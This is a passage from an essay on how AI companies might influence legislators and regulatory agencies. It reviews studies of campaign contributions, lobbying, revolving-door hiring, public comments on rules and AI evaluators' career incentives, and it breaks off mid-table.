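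How much a company gains from this depends on what it fears. Without a federal law, the state laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in force, which Leading the Future set out to prevent. But California's law doesn't let the state block a model's release, so a company that worries most about that is better off with the state laws than with the Senate bill.

It is hard to show that industry caused the delay. Congress fails to act on most issues, and the fight over preemption would have slowed an AI bill even if no company had lobbied. Safety groups helped hold up the Obernolte-Trahan draft because they thought it conceded too much. Without evidence of what companies did to prevent a law, the delay doesn't pass Carpenter and Moss's test.

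Money can also influence legislators without winning an election. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to introduce an AI bill, and nobody would find out. In How crypto and AI lost the midterms, White argues that crypto super PACs get much of their power from legislators' fear of them. Fairshake, the largest, boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races. White found that it had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. It took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, but Brown won a seat back in 2026 in spite of it. She thinks legislators now find the crypto groups much less frightening.

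The same may be true of the AI networks. Even if Bores's defeat frightened many legislators, it did not stop them from writing bills. House committees approved eleven over the same summer. Some of these might have been stricter if their sponsors hadn't been worried about money, but the number of bills doesn't show whether that happened. The network that supported Bores outspent the one that attacked him, so a legislator who introduces a strict bill can now expect AI money on both sides, but can't be sure how much.

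### When attention moves on

Culpepper's theory may offer less hope than it seems to, because public attention rarely lasts. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how people typically discover a problem with alarm, realise what it would cost to solve, and gradually lose interest, often before anyone has solved it. AI companies, by contrast, will care about the rules for testing models for as long as they are in business.

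Opinion polls are a poor guide to whether attention will last. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Someone can tell a pollster this and never think about it when voting. Public support gives politicians an opportunity to back regulation, but the political risk of ignoring it depends on how salient the issue is to voters.

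Even at its height, public attention to AI covered only some of the decisions that set a risk tolerance. Debate over the Obernolte-Trahan draft was mostly about whether states could keep their own laws. Few people outside Washington argued about the draft's definitions, although the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that one of them dealt with how much mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable. A company that lost the fight over preemption could still gain a great deal from a change to that definition, and could ask a committee's staff for it as easily as it could later ask an agency.

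The Senate negotiations in September show that lawmakers can work on a prominent issue mostly out of public view. AI was in the news every day, and the senators were discussing whether the government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model. Their main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests. They had published no text, and there was no vote for voters to follow. What the public knew came from a Reuters report, whose sources included a lobbyist taking part in the talks.

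Rival companies can make up for some of the missing public attention. Anthropic can pay people to read a long bill after the public has lost interest, and Public First can advertise against a clause that OpenAI's investors like. But Anthropic's draft bill limited the government's blocking power to imminent dangers. If OpenAI and Google were content with that limit, no AI company would have had a reason to spend money to change it.

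## What money and lobbying get from legislators

Political scientists and economists have found little evidence that campaign contributions change how members of the US Congress vote. They have found better evidence that contributions get donors meetings and small amendments, and that lobbyists do work that legislators' staff don't have time for. A company that wanted to keep the word "imminent" in an AI bill would need these smaller favours more than votes.

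### Votes and share prices

It is hard to tell what a contribution buys, because donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them. Donald Trump, for example, had supported the energy industry since he first became a candidate (Kellogg Insight, 2017), though some people thought he favored it as president in return for the nearly $1 million that energy companies gave his 2016 campaign.

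Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Most tested whether legislators voted with an industry more often if they had received more money from its political action committees (PACs), which collect donations and pass them on to candidates. In about three out of four cases, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support.

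Ansolabehere and his colleagues also analysed the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how often each member voted with it. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs went with a rise of about two points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican went with a rise of more than 30. When they compared each member's ratings only with that same member's ratings at other times, the effect of the money disappeared.

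"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003) argued that interest groups had little leverage because most campaign money came from individuals, typically in small amounts. The paper predates super PACs. A legislator could replace a PAC's cheque with 50 small donations, but can't so easily match the millions that a super PAC like Leading the Future might spend on the other side.

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch used share prices instead of votes to test whether politicians reward their donors, in a 2020 study they summarised for the Cato Institute. If politicians do, a company should become more valuable when a candidate it supported wins. Successful companies may be good at picking winners, so the researchers concentrated on very close elections, where the result is largely luck. Across nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies, they found that companies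 whose candidates barely won did no better than companies whose candidates barely lost. A second test, based on betting odds during Senate campaigns, gave nearly identical results.

The study rules out an average gain of more than 0.3 percent of a company's value, which is $1.5 billion for a company worth $500 billion. The looser safety standard in the earlier hypothetical example was worth $200 million to the firm, or 0.04 percent of $500 billion, so the study could easily have missed a favour of that size. It would also miss any favour that a company could get from whichever candidate won.

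Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, studied close special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections, and got a very different result. Companies that had backed the winners gained 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their equity value relative to those that had backed the losers. Special elections are rare, though, so the larger study is probably a better guide to what usually happens.

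Averages can also hide effects on close votes. A group buying votes has no reason to buy more than it needs, so vote buying should produce many narrow victories. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* examines two decades of House votes and finds a link between narrowly passed bills and well-timed contributions. Narrow margins alone are weak evidence, because party leaders also try to gather just enough votes, but the timing of the contributions is harder to explain without vote buying. Lalisse (2022), in *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting*, predicted votes with more than 90 percent accuracy and found that a legislator's funders were an independent predictor in both chambers. This is weaker evidence, because the same pattern would appear if donors were good at choosing legislators who already agreed with them.

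### Meetings

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) used an experiment to avoid the problem that donors give to legislators who already favor them. In the summer of 2013, a liberal group called CREDO Action asked 191 House offices, all of the same party, for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend. The email to a randomly chosen third of the offices called these people "active political donors". The other offices got the same email, except that it called them "concerned constituents".

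When the email mentioned donations, 12.5 percent of offices (about eight of 64) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent (about three of 127) when it didn't. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but with so few meetings the size of the effect is very uncertain. The chance of getting a meeting with anyone was only slightly higher for donors, at 48 percent compared with 43 percent.

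The email didn't say that these people had given to that legislator, so a donor who had, and who knew the legislator personally, might be even more likely to get a meeting. But getting a meeting is not the same as changing a law, and Kalla and Broockman accept that their results show little about how contributions affect legislation. Only nine of the 191 legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, and Congress never voted on it.

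Donors don't seem to get special treatment everywhere in government. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how municipalities in five states handled public records requests and found no evidence that donors had better access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). Officials are legally required to answer these requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom they meet.

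### Small amendments

Political scientist Amy McKay studied whether lobby groups got what they asked for in writing. In 2009, nearly 900 groups sent comments to the Senate Finance Committee while it was working on what became the Affordable Care Act. For *Buying Amendments?* (2019) and a later book, McKay compared the comments with the legislation, including 564 amendments that senators offered in committee. She used plagiarism-detection software, among other methods, to find text that senators had taken from lobbyists.

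According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, contributions raised a group's predicted chance of getting a requested amendment from 7 percent to 26 percent. Groups that gave to members of the committee had 41 percent of their preferences included in the chairman's draft, compared with 22 percent for groups that didn't. Groups that hosted a fundraiser for a senator also had much better odds of getting a requested amendment. The link between money and results was stronger for committee amendments than for votes and floor debate.

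McKay argues that contributions are most likely to work when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting negative attention. Culpepper makes a similar argument about quiet politics, but McKay's applies to parts of a bill. Even in the Affordable Care Act, one of the most prominent bills in decades, groups could get small changes that hardly anybody noticed.

McKay's evidence is weaker than experimental evidence because nobody assigned the contributions at random. A group may have given money to a senator who already planned to help it. Most of the amendments also never made it into the bill. In a review of the book, the Independent Institute adds that the politicians most willing to be lobbied tend to have the least power over policy.

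Still, money could have a large effect on a clause and almost none on recorded votes. Suppose a bill lets the government block an AI model that poses a foreseeable risk of catastrophe. Several weeks before the vote, one senator, influenced by a donor, gets the committee to change "foreseeable" to "foreseeable and imminent". The bill then passes by 70 votes to 30, as it would have without the change. A researcher who compared donations to the 70 with donations to the 30 would find no effect, because all 100 senators voted on the same amended text.

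Senators also risk less by adding two words than by casting an unpopular vote. Party leaders keep track of votes, and opponents can use them in advertisements, but opponents would have trouble making an advertisement about the word "imminent".

A PAC can usually give a senator no more than $5,000 per election, so even a small effect on the wording could justify a contribution. If McKay's figures of 7 and 26 percent apply and one in ten of these amendments becomes law, the contribution would raise the chance of changing the law by 1.9 percentage points. If the change was worth $200 million to the firm and cost the public $600 million, as in the earlier example, the firm would gain $3.8 million on average and the public would lose $11.4 million.

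A favour to one lobby group in a health bill usually changes a small part of a very long law. An AI safety bill may have only one phrase that sets the level of risk at which the government can act, so a single amendment could change how much risk the whole law allows.

### Free staff work

Contributions may not be the main way that lobbyists affect a bill. If legislators sold their votes, lobbyists would concentrate on the undecided ones, but they spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. The sums also seem too small to buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites a study in which farm PACs raised their contributions by only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill.

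Hall and Deardorff suggest that lobbyists don't usually try to change legislators' minds. A legislator cares about many subjects and has too few staff to cover them all. A lobbyist knows one subject well and can offer research, speeches, draft amendments and news about what other legislators plan to do. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because the legislator's office has to put in some of its own time to use it.

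Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 10 of them on AI. A lobbyist offers two hours of work for every hour the office spends on AI, so the office moves five hours there from other issues. Work on AI rises from 10 hours a week to 45, with 15 from the office and 30 from the lobbyist. The legislator's opinions haven't changed, but the legislator can now do much more to act on them.

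This theory explains why lobbyists help their allies in the legislature, and why legislators meet public-interest groups that have no money to give but can supply research. But it doesn't show how much legislation would differ without lobbyists.

For AI, the theory implies that a company can find a senator who already opposes strict testing and help write the amendment, without needing to persuade a sceptical one. This would be hard to classify under Carpenter and Moss's test, because the company acts on purpose and may well change the law, but the senator sincerely supports the change and might have proposed it without help.

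State legislators often have even less staff time. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and conservative state legislators together to write bills that any state can adopt. It found that legislators relied more on these bills when they had less time and fewer resources to write their own. This shows that a shortage of staff gives outsiders more control over a bill's wording. It doesn't prove that ALEC changed legislators' views, since many of them probably agreed with its aims. State legislatures have been the main source of American AI law, and in 2025 more than 100 AI bills became law across 38 states.

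### Lobbyists who used to work for senators

Lobbyists sell personal connections as well as knowledge. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, followed lobbyists who had once worked in a senator's office and found that their revenue fell by 24 percent when that senator left office. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had more seniority and sat on more powerful committees.

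The lobbyists presumably knew as much about policy the day after the senator left as the day before, so the study is good evidence that clients were paying for the connection itself. It doesn't show what the clients got from it, which might have been a favourable amendment or only a returned phone call. Joshua McCrain found in a 2018 study that lobbyists' connections to current congressional staff are also valuable, which makes sense if the staff do most of the drafting.

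Congressional staff, like agency staff, can hope for industry jobs, although people usually raise the revolving door as an argument against agencies. A committee lawyer who negotiates an AI bill may learn a great deal about the subject and then double their salary by lobbying on it.

### AI hearings and a trip to Austin

There is less direct evidence about what AI companies have supplied to Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the one where Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency. Leach argues that the technology industry dominated the hearings and that senators took up three of the industry's ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead of China.

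Senators sometimes sounded more certain than the industry. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI could one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

But industry's dominance depends on how one counts the witnesses. Leach's appendix lists 21 and classes eight purely as technology industry. Only three represented frontier AI firms: OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Several others had some connection to the industry but were hardly its advocates. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development.

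It is also unclear who influenced whom. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who told the subcommittee that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Blumenthal told a hearing that he didn't expect a pause to happen, but he soon proposed a licensing system with Josh Hawley. The study shows whom senators heard and how they talked about AI, but it doesn't show that the testimony weakened any bill.

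A trip in May 2026 gave technology companies more private access to congressional aides. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a dozen aides spent three days in Austin, Texas, with executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The ITI Institute, a nonprofit linked to a technology trade group, paid for the trip. The aides included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force.

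Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page draft AI bill four days after the aides got back. Obernolte had been working on the bill for months, so the timing alone does not show that the trip influenced it. The trade group welcomed the draft's limits on state laws, but the group and its members had lobbied for voluntary standards, and the draft required outside safety audits twice a year. Showing that the trip mattered would require finding a change in the text that an aide made because of it. The trip is better evidence of access, since three days of tours and dinners are far more than the 30 minutes that CREDO Action's members asked for.

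### Expertise dependence in Congress

Legislators and agencies both depend on outsiders for expertise, although people who think agencies are easier to capture often cite this dependence as a reason. The help they need is mostly different. An agency that tests AI models needs the company's data and engineers, while a legislator needs someone to explain the subject, draft a clause and work out what a rival's amendment would do.

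Rival companies, universities and safety groups can supply much of this. A safety group can tell a senator that "imminent" is weaker than "material", and the senator can check this with a committee lawyer. Checking is harder when the right wording depends on facts that only the companies have, such as how often their tests find dangerous capabilities before release. An agency with inspection powers could look at the test records, but a senator's office would usually have to take the company's word.

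Mistakes can also last longer in a statute. An agency that relies on a misleading test of one model may be able to correct its methods before it evaluates the next. If Congress uses the same test to define a dangerous model, the definition will apply to every later model until Congress passes another law, and companies that benefit from the definition can keep it by blocking the new law at any one stage.

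## What comments, expertise and career prospects get from agencies

Companies mostly try to influence agency officials with information, and sometimes with the prospect of a job. Researchers know most about written comments on proposed rules, because agencies usually publish them. Comments from businesses and wealthy organisations seem to change rules more often than other comments. But agencies cite many comments without changing the rule, and a company may get what it wants before the comment period begins.

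### Whose comments change rules

One of the first studies, by Marissa Golden in 1998, looked at eleven rules from three agencies. Businesses sent many of the comments, but Golden found little evidence that they had undue influence.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) covered more rules and reached a different conclusion. It analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business comments influenced the final rules but other comments didn't. Businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

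A separate study of 40 rules, Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), found that interest groups had less influence on a rule when Congress was paying attention to it. The president's attention made no such difference. This is some evidence against the idea that Congress and agencies usually serve an industry together, because if they did, attention from Congress would help the industry.

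"Business" includes both corner shops and global banks. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) looked at differences in wealth instead. They collected all 264,709 comments on the rules that seven agencies proposed under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and matched about 53,000 of them to organisations with financial records. About 12 percent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 percent of credit unions. On average, banks that commented had more than three times the assets of banks that didn't.

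Carpenter and his colleagues measured success by looking for phrases of ten or more words that appeared in a comment and in the final rule but not in the proposal. By this measure, richer companies did better than poorer ones, though the pattern was less clear for non-profits. Most of the advantage seemed to come from expertise, while campaign donations and spending on lobbyists explained little of it. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of the comment's words appearing in the final rule.

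The highest-scoring comment came from a law firm working for the US Chamber of Commerce and several companies. It included a marked-up copy of a proposed rule on whistleblowers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted several of the changes. But another of the top five came from Occupy the SEC, an activist group that asked the agency to close a loophole in a rule on banks' investments, and the SEC closed it. A group without much money can sometimes succeed if its members know the subject well enough.

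Sending more comments doesn't seem to substitute well for expertise. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* found little evidence that mass comment campaigns make success more likely, which supports Croley's claim that repeating a comment adds almost nothing. Coalitions that enlisted more members of Congress did better. But Kinnard's *Why Comment?* (2026) found that the SEC was no more responsive to powerful members of Congress, such as committee chairs, than to others. The agency responded more to members who sent better comments.

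### Comments that agencies cite but don't follow

Carpenter and his colleagues count words in a rule's preamble as well as in its binding text. Agencies use the preamble to explain the rule and answer comments, so an agency that quotes a bank's argument and then rejects it could raise the bank's score.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) suggests that this is a serious problem. Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Tran and colleagues, summarising the study, note that agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly comments from well-resourced groups. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

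Holm and Goodwin (2025) report in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* that organised interests send massive comments that seem aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

How often an agency cites a commenter can be a poor measure of the commenter's influence. Suppose an agency cites a frontier AI firm 30 times in a rule on model testing and a university lab six times. If it changed the binding text in 10% of the firm's cases and half of the lab's, each got three changes, even though the firm was cited five times as often. The agency may have cited the firm so often only because the firm was more likely to sue.

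Love's result still leaves about a third of citations that did come with a change, and one change can matter a great deal if it concerns the test a model has to pass. *DOCKET* (2026) looked more closely at wording, using 1,000 pairs that each matched a comment with a provision the agency had altered or added. A language model sorted the pairs into four groups:

- In 13.8 percent, the final rule adopted wording from the comment.
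- In 15.8 percent, it dealt with the commenter's concern in the agency's own words.
- In 35.0 percent, the comment and the provision were on the same topic, but there was no sign of influence.
- In 35.4 percent, the agency rejected the suggestion.

A human checker confirmed 80 percent of the labels in the first group. The sample contained only provisions that had changed, so the share of all comments that affect a rule's wording is probably lower.

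Agencies also change many provisions that nobody has commented on. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules into individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties. Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations, but the EPA revised about half of all 12,243, so at least close to nine in ten revisions involved obligations that no commenter in the sample addressed. The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed and 52 percent of the rest. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

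Fan and Yao probably missed some industry comments. More than half of the comments in their full EPA collection consisted only of attached files, and they recovered the text of only a sample of these. Organisations often send comments as attachments, so a long industry letter may have covered some of the obligations that seemed to have no comments.

### Proposals written with the comments in mind

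All these studies start with the published proposal. But an agency can often guess who will object to a rule and adjust the proposal before anyone comments, and a study that compares the proposal with the final rule will miss that influence. Brian Libgober addressed this problem in *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (2020).

Suppose an agency's staff want to require 12 weeks of testing before a company releases an AI model. A frontier AI firm says it will fight anything longer than four weeks, so the agency proposes four. The firm sends a short comment in support, and the final rule requires four weeks. A researcher comparing the proposed and final rules would find no change and conclude that the firm had no influence, although it had cut the testing period by two thirds.

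A firm can also look powerful when it has changed nothing, because an agency that wants four weeks could propose eight and then give way. In the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised about 12 major rules, but he suspected that agencies might ask for too much at first to look responsive. Agencies also made changes more readily when commenters only wanted clearer language than when they wanted a different policy.

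*Responsive or Preemptive Bureaucracy?* (Potter 2013) offers another reason why a change to a proposed rule might not be a concession to industry. In its model, an agency writes a proposal that Congress and the president will accept, then uses interest groups' feedback to win concessions from both. A change that appears to please industry may be what the agency wanted from the start.

Companies can also lobby the White House while its budget office reviews a rule. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to them. A study of public comments could wrongly attribute changes that lobbyists won at the White House to the agency's comment process, or miss changes made before the proposal was published.

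Much of this work doesn't appear in lobbying disclosures. Libgober and Carpenter (2024), in *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, show that many of the most powerful advocates before financial agencies can describe what they do as legal work, which the disclosure law exempts. The lobbying totals that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for 2025 may therefore leave out some of what they spent to influence agencies.

### The evidence in comments on AI

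Wagner's theory of information capture implies that AI companies could overwhelm an agency with technical material. In November 2026 Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in comments to federal agencies. They found 40 dockets, or public files, on AI that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. These came from ten agencies and contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, as well as mass mailings and files they couldn't read. Businesses had sent 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

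They then extracted about 26,500 citations and compared how often each type of commenter cited evidence in comments of the same length. The table shows the results relative to businesses, so 2 means twice as many citations.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
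| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | No clear difference |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while trade groups, which often represent the same companies, relied more on law and government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their trade groups may divide the work.

Businesses weren't unusual in citing their own work either. About 56 percent of the commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but only 38 commenters accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade groups. Preprints, which are papers that haven't yet been through peer review, made up 64 percent of businesses' self-citations and 38 percent of universities', though businesses made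 only 117 self-citations.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. Companies supplied less documented evidence than universities and civil society groups, and officials who relied on the comments would have seen plenty of outside research.

This is useful evidence against a simple version of Wagner's theory, but the study's methods could hide the problem she describes. Wagner worried about the volume of comments, and the comparison holds their length constant. The researchers also removed every attachment after the first, including reports and research papers, so a firm that sent a short letter with 2,000 pages of test results would be counted as sending only the letter. Citations are also a poor measure of what a frontier AI firm knows that others don't. A company that describes an unpublished test of its own model may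 not cite anything, though officials would probably take the description seriously. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators in which respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

Most of the 40 dockets also seem to have been requests for information, in which an agency asks for views before proposing a rule. A company has less reason to fight over details at that stage. Many of the dockets haven't led to regulation, so the study can measure what commenters supplied but not what agencies adopted. It shows that universities and civil society groups, which Wagner feared would stop taking part, did comment, but it doesn't show who persuaded the officials.

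### Pleasing a future employer or displaying skill

An official who hopes for an industry job can improve their chances in two ways. They can go easy on a future employer, which is the danger in Laffont and Tirole's model. Or they can show skill by doing the government's work well, since companies will pay for people who understand how regulators think. The revolving door makes officials weaker regulators in the first case and tougher ones in the second, at least until they leave.

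Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of the first in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). They studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners later join law firms that apply for patents for clients. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and they were also generous to other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring.

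Favouritism is a more likely explanation than examiners wanting to work for firms that submit good applications. The extra patents were linked with hiring, and they tended to receive fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality.

Ed deHaan and three colleagues got mostly the opposite result in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed more than 300 SEC lawyers who had worked on civil cases about misleading company accounts. Most of the evidence suggested that lawyers who later left for private law firms had been tougher at the SEC, judging by outcomes such as the damages the agency won. Lawyers in Washington, DC, showed some signs of leniency. The result is weaker evidence about motives than the patent study, because ambitious lawyers may both fight harder and be more likely to leave, even if they aren't trying to impress anyone.

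Patent examiners and SEC lawyers differ in who gains from their leniency. A patent examiner who approves a weak application helps the law firm that filed it, and that firm may soon be hiring. An SEC lawyer who goes easy on a company mainly helps that company, but the lawyer's next employer is usually a law firm that defends other companies and wants someone who knows how to win these cases. Lawsuits are also public, so many possible employers can see how well the lawyer did.

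### Career incentives for AI evaluators

People who test AI models for a government are in a position more like the patent examiner's. The best-paid jobs for people with their skills are at the few frontier AI firms whose models they test. If a lenient report lets a firm release a model sooner, it directly benefits a possible future employer. A later section discusses the staff of the US testing centre.

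Rivalry between the firms could reward strict evaluators. Suppose that five firms might hire an evaluator, and that a harsh report on one firm's model lowers the chance of a job offer from that firm by 10 percentage points. If the report impresses the other four, and each becomes 2.5 points more likely to make an offer, the evaluator can expect the same number of offers as before. This works only if the other firms learn who did the testing and how good it was. If the results are confidential, the tested firm is the only potential employer that sees them, and the evaluator loses the 10 points with no offsetting gain. The other firms might also be reluctant to hire someone known for recommending delays, since they have their own models to release.

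Evaluators who want to display their skill could still do part of the work better. AI companies employ people to find dangerous capabilities before outsiders do, so an evaluator who finds one that the company missed has shown a skill it may want to hire. The company might even welcome the discovery if it can fix the problem quickly, but it has much less reason to welcome a judgement that the remaining risk is too high and the release must wait.

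An evaluator could therefore satisfy both motives by searching hard for dangers and then describing them as tolerable. The testing would look strict to anyone counting the problems found, even if career prospects were influencing how much risk evaluators accepted.

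## Studies that compare influence on legislators and officials directly

Most researchers have studied influence on either legislators or agencies, and their results are hard to compare. For instance, McKay's success rates for donors come from one health bill, while Shapiro's success rates for commenters come from 12 agency rules and include requests for clearer wording. A few economists and political scientists have studied politicians and officials together.

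### What politicians and officials want

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, asked which decisions a society should give to elected politicians and which to appointed officials. In their model, politicians want to be re-elected, so they only need to do well enough for voters to prefer them to an average challenger. Senior officials want to look as able as possible to their professional peers and future employers. The result of a policy is

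y = θ + a + ε

where θ is the policymaker's ability, a is effort and ε is luck. Other people see only y. Let σ²_θ be how much ability varies between people and σ²_ε how much luck varies. Policymakers work harder until the cost of a little more effort equals

- σ²_θ / (σ²_θ + σ²_ε) for an official, and
- 1 / √(2π(σ²_θ + σ²_ε)) for a politician.

If σ²_ε is 1 and σ²_θ rises from 1 to 4, the official's figure rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the politician's falls from 0.28 to 0.18. When people differ a lot in ability, good results are a strong sign of ability, so an official gains more by producing them. A politician's re-election then depends less on effort. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials are better at difficult technical tasks, which would presumably include testing AI models.

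Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (2008), the second part of this work, considers what happens when an organised group has a large stake in the policy. The group can offer anyone a bribe, which is illegal, but it can also legally help a politician with campaign contributions. In simplified notation, bribing an official is worthwhile only if

G − R ≥ qZ

where G is what the group gains, R is what the official gives up in reputation and extra effort, q is the chance of getting caught and Z is the penalty. If the courts work well, bribery doesn't pay, but contributions may still buy favours from a politician. Alesina and Tabellini therefore think officials should usually handle policies that set a small, powerful interest against the general public, such as the regulation of electricity companies. Where bribery goes unpunished, officials lose much of this advantage.

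Their formula is less reassuring when G is very large. In the earlier hypothetical example, the firm gains $200 million from a looser safety standard. If R is small and the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the penalty has to be as bad for the official as losing $2 billion. A prison sentence might be enough, but a fine wouldn't. The firm could also offer a later job, which is often legal. Alesina and Tabellini acknowledge that the revolving door may make technical experts easier to buy than politicians.

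They also think politicians make better decisions when nobody can be sure what the public will want, and officials do when politicians would be short-sighted. Both conditions seem to hold for catastrophic AI risk. One solution is to let politicians choose the goal and officials the means, as in Britain, where the government sets the inflation target and the central bank sets interest rates. For AI, a legislature might set the highest yearly chance of a catastrophe it would accept and leave an agency to design the tests.

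### Who lobbies where

Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty (2013), in *Business as usual*, used federal and state data to compare which groups registered to lobby legislatures and which registered to lobby agencies. They had four main findings:

- Groups did a substantial amount of lobbying of agencies relative to legislatures.
- The vast majority of groups lobbied the legislature, and a large proportion also lobbied agencies.
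- Business groups dominated the lobbying of agencies at least as much as they dominated the lobbying of legislatures.
- The amount of lobbying on a policy area in one venue was strongly related to the amount in the other.

The third finding suggests that moving a decision from one venue to the other is unlikely to keep it away from business lobbyists. Subgovernment theory would predict the fourth finding, but there are simpler explanations. An important subject attracts lobbyists to both venues, and a new statute often gives an agency rules to write, which the same groups then want to influence.

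Registrations show which groups took part but not whether they got what they wanted. Suppose companies make up 70 percent of the registered groups in both venues, but the legislature grants 10 percent of their requests and the agency grants 40 percent. The registrations would look the same for both. They could even mislead readers about a thoroughly captured agency, because a company has little reason to lobby officials who already agree with it.

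### Lobbying after a bill has passed

Many groups keep lobbying on a bill after Congress passes it. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You 2014) matched lobbying reports with 174 contested bills that became law between 2001 and 2010. Where the timing was clear, about 44 percent of the lobbying came after the final vote in Congress. The timing was not always clear because lobbyists report only the period in which they worked. Counting all the unclear cases as "before" reduces the share to 37 percent. Groups spent about as much per issue after the vote as before it, roughly $50,000 in each report.

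You's explanation is that laws leave many details to agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act, for instance, left them at least 243 financial rules to write. Two large derivatives exchanges, the CME Group and IntercontinentalExchange, opposed the Act, but after it passed they fought each other over a rule limiting the size of traders' positions. In You's model, a company has an incentive to let others pay for lobbying on a bill that affects the whole industry, but has more reason to pay for lobbying on details that could benefit it in particular. Companies with small market shares were more likely to join the lobbying at this later stage.

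This suggests that AI companies might unite against a testing law and then split over which tests the agency should require. Their rivalry could help the agency, since each company would have a reason to point out flaws in a test that favoured a competitor.

The study measured lobbying effort, so it can't show whether lobbying worked better before or after the vote. Some of the later lobbying may also have been aimed at Congress, which can amend a law or refuse to fund it. The share of lobbying that came after the vote ranged from 17 percent for bills passed in 2001 and 2002 to 49 percent for those passed in 2009 and 2010.

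### European lobbyists and the people they meet

*Shop till you drop?* (Pakull, Marshall and Bernhagen, 2020) uses a 2015 survey in which 734 interest groups reported how often they had sought access to various European Union bodies. The survey covered associations, not individual companies. The table compares business groups with other groups that had similar budgets and supplied technical information about as often. A number above 1 means that business groups had higher odds of lobbying more frequently.

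| Whom the groups lobbied | Odds for business groups relative to others |
|---|---|
| Departments of the European Commission, which drafts laws | 1.1 (no clear difference) |
| Members of the European Parliament who lead work on a bill (rapporteurs) | 1.5 |
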